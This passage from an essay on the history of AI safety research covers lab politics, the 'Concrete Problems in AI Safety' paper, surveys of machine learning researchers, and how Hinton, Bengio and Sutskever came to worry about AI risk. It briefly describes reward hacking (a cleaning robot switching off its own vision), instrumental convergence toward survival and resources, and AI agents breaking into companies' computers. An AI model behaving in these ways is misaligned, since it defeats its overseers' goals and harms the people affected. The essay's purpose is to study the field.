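More early experimenters would probably not have gotten the Superalignment team its computing power. The team had skilled people but lacked someone senior whom management would not refuse. A larger group of experimenters in 2016 would have had a better chance of producing such a person, since some of them would have been promoted, as Amodei was. But labs mostly promote people for work on capabilities, so the people best placed to defend a safety team might also have been those who did the most to speed up AI.

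A larger group might also have gotten clearer rules while the companies were small. Staff can at least see when a company abandons a written rule. OpenAI promised computing power with no agreed way to measure it, and Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies on outside investigators during METR's investigation. Experimenters know how much a vague computing budget can hurt a project, and if there had been more than two or three of them, someone might have had time to negotiate a better one.

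All of this is hard to test, because there are only a few leading labs and the same people have moved between them. Leike has worked at three. Routes of influence that look separate were also closely connected. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. If these people led OpenAI to take safety more seriously, it would be hard to say how much was due to Karnofsky's board seat and how much to the researchers.

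Staff also choose where to work, which can make one lab look more committed to safety than another even if nobody influences anyone. Suppose one lab has 100 employees and another has 50, and a fifth of the staff at each care strongly about safety. If ten of those people move from the larger lab to the smaller one, the share falls to 11% at the first and rises to 33% at the second.

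## What changed machine learning researchers' minds about alignment?

Safety researchers find it easier to get students, jobs and computing power when other machine learning researchers think their subject matters, but for a long time most did not. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the publication Transformer that academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. The value of early experimenters' standing in machine learning depends on what changed other researchers' minds.

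There are three likely explanations, and each predicts a different pattern. If experimental papers earned respect for safety research, researchers' opinion of it should have improved gradually from 2016, when more of these papers began to appear. If the models' abilities changed researchers' minds, opinion should have improved sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If arguments from trusted colleagues persuaded them, researchers should have changed their minds one at a time, often after a particular talk or conversation.

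These patterns can overlap. AI was also improving quickly before ChatGPT, so the models' abilities could have caused concern to rise even before its release.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The best-known early attempt to interest machine learning researchers came in June 2016, from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause accidents, and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

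1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
3. **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
4. **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
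5. **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer gave the system the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when the designer can recognise good behaviour but checking it often is impractical. Problems with safe exploration and distributional shift arise during or after learning, even when the objective is right.

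Amodei and colleagues wrote for readers who distrusted talk of superintelligence. They said "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to vague speculation, as some critics had complained. They tied each problem to existing research where there was any, and suggested experiments people could run right away. They also said AI would probably be overwhelmingly good for humanity.

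Amodei and colleagues' treatment of side effects is typical. A designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered limiting the robot's "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions can control the future. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A machine learning researcher could work on any of these problems without having an opinion about superintelligence.

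The paper reports no new experiments, so its influence is better evidence that machine learning researchers were persuaded by good presentation and by authors they already respected than that they were persuaded by results.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) supplied terms that lasted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and connects its side-effects problem to a test in DeepMind's Gridworlds. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its example of a cleaning robot with a wet mop to explain accidents, but notes that a later survey of the field broadened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on whole systems.

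People who write about safety were always likely to cite "Concrete Problems", but machine learning researchers in general were slow to take up the subject. In the count of conference papers described earlier, very few papers before 2023 were about safety. If "Concrete Problems" and the experiments that followed it won over many researchers, most of them did not start publishing safety research for years.

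### What researchers told surveys

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts helped to survey researchers who had published at leading conferences, using nearly the same questions each time. One question was whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it did at the time, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". The surveys defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying long-term threats to human existence.

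Another question asked people to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019.

| Survey | People who took part | Wanted safety research prioritised more | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (median) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) |
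|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 5% | 9% |
| 2019 | 524 | 68% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 5% | 9% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. In a table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, the answers favouring more safety research add up to 47%, while later accounts give 49%. Many people also saw only some of the questions, and in 2016 only 167 answered the one about priorities.

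The 2019 survey needs the most caution. Its 68% figure comes from a 2021 paper on ethics and governance by Zhang and colleagues, and its 2% figure comes from a separate paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used forecasts from 296 researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so the drop to 2% may have come from the wording.

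Even so, support for safety research rose too much between 2016 and 2022 for chance to explain it. With 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10 percentage points, and the actual difference was about 20. The rise also came before ChatGPT, since the 2022 survey closed in early August. If the 2019 figure is even roughly comparable, most of the rise came before GPT-3 as well.

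*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey from October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, in which researchers' support for safety research was almost unchanged. A rise of ten points would very probably have shown up. The average chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. ChatGPT did affect their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. They now expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than they had said in 2022.

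Survey respondents also assessed Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2022, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 54% in 2023. Fewer thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, though that share rose from 9% in 2016 to 27% in 2022. Researchers could therefore take the problem seriously and still see no reason to change what they worked on.

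The timing therefore fits a gradual growth in respect for safety research better than a jump after ChatGPT. So does researchers' median estimate of the danger, which was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Safety research seems to have gained respect without researchers becoming more afraid.

This does not show that experiments were the cause. Few safety experiments existed by 2019, and it's hard to believe they had changed the minds of a fifth of the field. Those years also brought DeepMind's victories at Go, a great deal of press coverage and growing concern about biased algorithms. In 2023 the survey team tested whether mentioning bias mattered by giving half the respondents an extra example of safety research, which was about making AI decisions fair. The example made no significant difference, but respondents may have been thinking of fairness without it.

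The people surveyed had also changed. Machine learning conferences grew enormously between 2016 and 2022, so a rise in the average may partly reflect newcomers. If the number of authors tripled, the original authors stayed at 49%, and 79% of the newcomers wanted more safety research, the total would be 69% without anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts contacted people from the earlier surveys again in 2022 to compare their answers over time, but its summary gives no separate results for them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results, reports that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. That is some evidence against a gap between generations, although it concerns the danger rather than how much priority safety research should have.

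Another weakness of the priority question is that it asks whether society should do more than it currently does, and by 2023 society was doing much more than in 2016. Someone who was satisfied in 2016 and still wanted more in 2023 must have raised their target considerably, so support could have grown somewhat even if responses stayed flat after 2022.

Low response rates are a further problem. About 17% of the people contacted replied in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The 2023 team kept its invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to reply, and offered participants $50. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), readers discussed whether MIRI's logo had affected who took part. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the survey, said there was no good way to tell.

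Some experts were already concerned before 2016. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a 31% chance that superhuman AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. In the later surveys, the mean probabilities for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" add up to 23% in 2016 and 31% in 2022. The experts and the questions were different, so these numbers can't show that concern fell and then recovered. They suggest that quite a few experts saw the danger before language models were capable enough to be a concern.

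### Surveys since ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 18%.

Whether the 2024 figure is an increase depends on the wording of the question. In 2023, researchers asked about such an outcome resulting from "future AI advances" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, while those asked about it resulting from people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely, but different people answered each question. The median doubled in just over a year if the 2024 figure is for the first wording,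 and did not change if it is for the second. SMARTmania does not specify which wording it used.

In a smaller poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop it. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

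In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have moved since then, as one would expect after AI agents started breaking into companies' computers. But a poll of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten points, and asking which speed makes people most optimistic is different from asking whether development should slow.

If concern jumped, it probably did so some time after ChatGPT's release. The number of safety papers grew fastest from 2024 on, which fits this timing. More capable models seem to have changed what researchers worked on more than how they answered surveys in 2023.

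### Which arguments researchers know and like

Alignment researchers' arguments probably didn't change most machine learning researchers' minds, because many of them don't seem to know those arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the oldest arguments in alignment, which holds that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

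The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. Field concludes that explaining the basics would help, but the worry could come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Some experts may also know an argument without knowing its name. For example, AI Impacts showed its respondents Russell's summary of the problem, which includes the idea that a capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources but doesn't use the term "instrumental convergence".

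Collin Burns and Vael Gates ran a more direct test in 2022. They asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to read or watch introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred material aimed at a machine learning audience. Most of it was by machine learning researchers, and it tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems". An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, both popular among people already concerned about AI, came last.

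This supports the view that standing matters, although it can't separate the author's effect from the style's. A talk by Gates, who was not a machine learning researcher, did well, while one by Christiano, who had as strong an experimental record as anyone in alignment, did not. The clearest common feature of the successful pieces was that they addressed machine learning researchers' concerns in familiar terms, which someone could learn to do without running experiments. The study was also a small pilot, and researchers may like an essay but still be far from changing their research because of it.

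Oliver Habryka said in 2022 that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, seemed to see his empirical work mainly as a way to convince others that alignment mattered. Cotra doubted that experiments on the models of the time could settle the argument. She said it was hard to think of a realistic test that would both reassure her and seem fair to people who disagreed with her.

### Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever

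Surveys rarely ask people why they changed their minds, but some well-known researchers have explained it themselves. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make deep learning possible, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away," but no longer did. In interviews that spring he mentioned how much the latest language models could do. He also made the more theoretical point that, unlike human brains, copies of a digital network can share what each learns almost instantly. He had come to think that this might make digital intelligence better than the biological kind.

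Neither reason depends on safety experiments. Hinton's own thinking about brains and computers helped change his mind, as did the models, but he did not need alignment researchers for that thinking.

Yoshua Bengio had been in contact with safety research for years before he became a prominent voice on extinction risk in 2023. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had helped pay for such research in his group. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He said they had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but it might now be only years away. He has since said that he knew of the arguments earlier and did not take them seriously enough.

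The grant evidently did not convince Bengio that the danger was urgent, but it may have prepared him to react when the models improved. By 2023 he had colleagues and students who worked on safety and knew the literature, so he could move into the subject quickly. Many other researchers were just as surprised by ChatGPT but continued their existing work.

In May 2023 both men signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey that October found no rise in concern among researchers generally, so the two men, though among the most respected people in the field, had not persuaded most of their colleagues within five months.

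Ilya Sutskever's case is the best evidence that argument can persuade machine learning researchers. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* gives Ngo's impression that Sutskever turned to alignment research largely because he had begun to take situational awareness seriously after Cotra gave a talk about it at OpenAI. Cotra had no record of machine learning experiments, so experimental standing can't explain why he listened to her. But OpenAI had employed safety researchers since 2016, and without them there might have been less interest in such a talk.

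Ngo worked at OpenAI, but this is his interpretation of Sutskever's motives. Sutskever also saw powerful models before almost anyone outside the company, which would have made it easier for him to believe that a model could come to know what it was. He had already expressed unease in the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, where he compared how a very advanced AI might treat people with how people treat animals. People don't hate animals, he said, but they don't ask their permission before building a motorway. The talk may have led him to turn this worry into a research plan.

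Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever are unusual, and all three were famous enough to change direction without much risk to their careers. Ngo says that other machine learning researchers struggled to follow through on alignment concepts even when they accepted them in principle, and he suspects this was partly because doing so would have affected their identities and career plans. (He now thinks that pursuing their acceptance was a mistake.) If he is right about careers, then jobs and publications in AI safety may have done more to win over ordinary researchers than arguments or demonstrations did.

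### Did MIRI put machine learning researchers off?

Some people in alignment think their own field delayed its acceptance. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi, who accused MIRI in late 2021 of contempt for experimental work, wrote that this attitude had been repelling outsiders for years. He said that several machine learning researchers had told him so, and that anyone who wanted to discuss alignment with researchers in that field first had to make clear that they did not share the attitude. He expected this was one of the main reasons machine learning researchers had not taken alignment seriously. He had also mentored three people who could think well about alignment but believed they needed advanced mathematics before they could contribute.

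Rob Bensinger called Shimi's charge plainly false, arguing that Shimi was confusing a low opinion of most existing alignment experiments with a low opinion of experiments in general. Bensinger said Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint was that researchers kept trying to control neural networks from the outside when they needed to understand what happened inside them. That was why Yudkowsky thought relatively well of Chris Olah, whose research is entirely about neural networks.

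Shimi withdrew much of what he had said. He said he had written in frustration and stated impressions as facts, and he added notes to three of his comments asking readers to insert "I feel like" before his judgements. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that other people's work was worthless and they were only pretending to care. He now thought Yudkowsky meant that the work might be interesting but did not bring a solution much closer. He also accepted that there were better explanations of MIRI's position than a belief that experiments are useless.

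He did not withdraw his claim about the effect on machine learning researchers. Bensinger's correction doesn't refute that claim, because people can be put off by an attitude they wrongly believe an institute has. Another participant told Bensinger that he had misjudged how MIRI looked to people who knew only its published work. Bensinger then conceded that the impression was understandable and that it was mostly up to MIRI to explain itself.

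A later part of the discussion shows why the impression was so common. One participant cited an experiment he had found informative, on whether larger models perform better or worse than smaller ones on data unlike their training data. Machine learning researchers had disagreed about the answer beforehand, and he had guessed wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he would not have been excited by the question, because neither answer had any clear bearing on alignment. A researcher who had spent a year on such an experiment would probably not have felt respected by that reply.

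It is hard to judge how much this mattered. Shimi was passing on what a few people had told him, and none of the surveys asked about MIRI. Hinton said he had been unconcerned earlier because he thought the danger was decades away, and that belief would have been enough to keep most researchers away from alignment however politely its advocates behaved. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought other people's worries about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, slightly fewer than the year before. Much distrust therefore remained, though not necessarily of MIRI, because the question covered anyone with such worries.

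### Academics and alignment in 2026

By the end of 2025, AI safety had become popular in universities. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that plenty of students wanted to work on it. She compared the older attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Some of that suspicion remains even though the field has become popular. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Krueger wrote in 2023 that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to think its users are overconfident beginners. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they told him that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with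 them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. Early experimenters with academic training would have known how to write the papers, but they might also have been too busy.

In 2024 Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe suggested another reason for the change, half in jest. They wrote that students need advisers, funders need grantees, and there is free pizza. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Some academics may have moved towards safety for the students and money, without changing their minds about the risk. That would explain why the number of safety papers grew so much faster than concern did in the surveys.

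Academics now depend on AI companies in a way they did not in 2016, when they could have run nearly any experiment in "Concrete Problems" on a university's own machines. A professor who becomes worried about alignment in 2026 may need a company's permission to study the systems that caused the worry. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that university computer science is not set up to train models that need 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

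Senior academics have nevertheless taken a leading role in setting priorities. Bengio, Russell and other professors sat on the 14-member steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to it. Public warnings have also become common. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the L.A. Times sought comment from Krueger for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). By then, Krueger was also running a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from AI.
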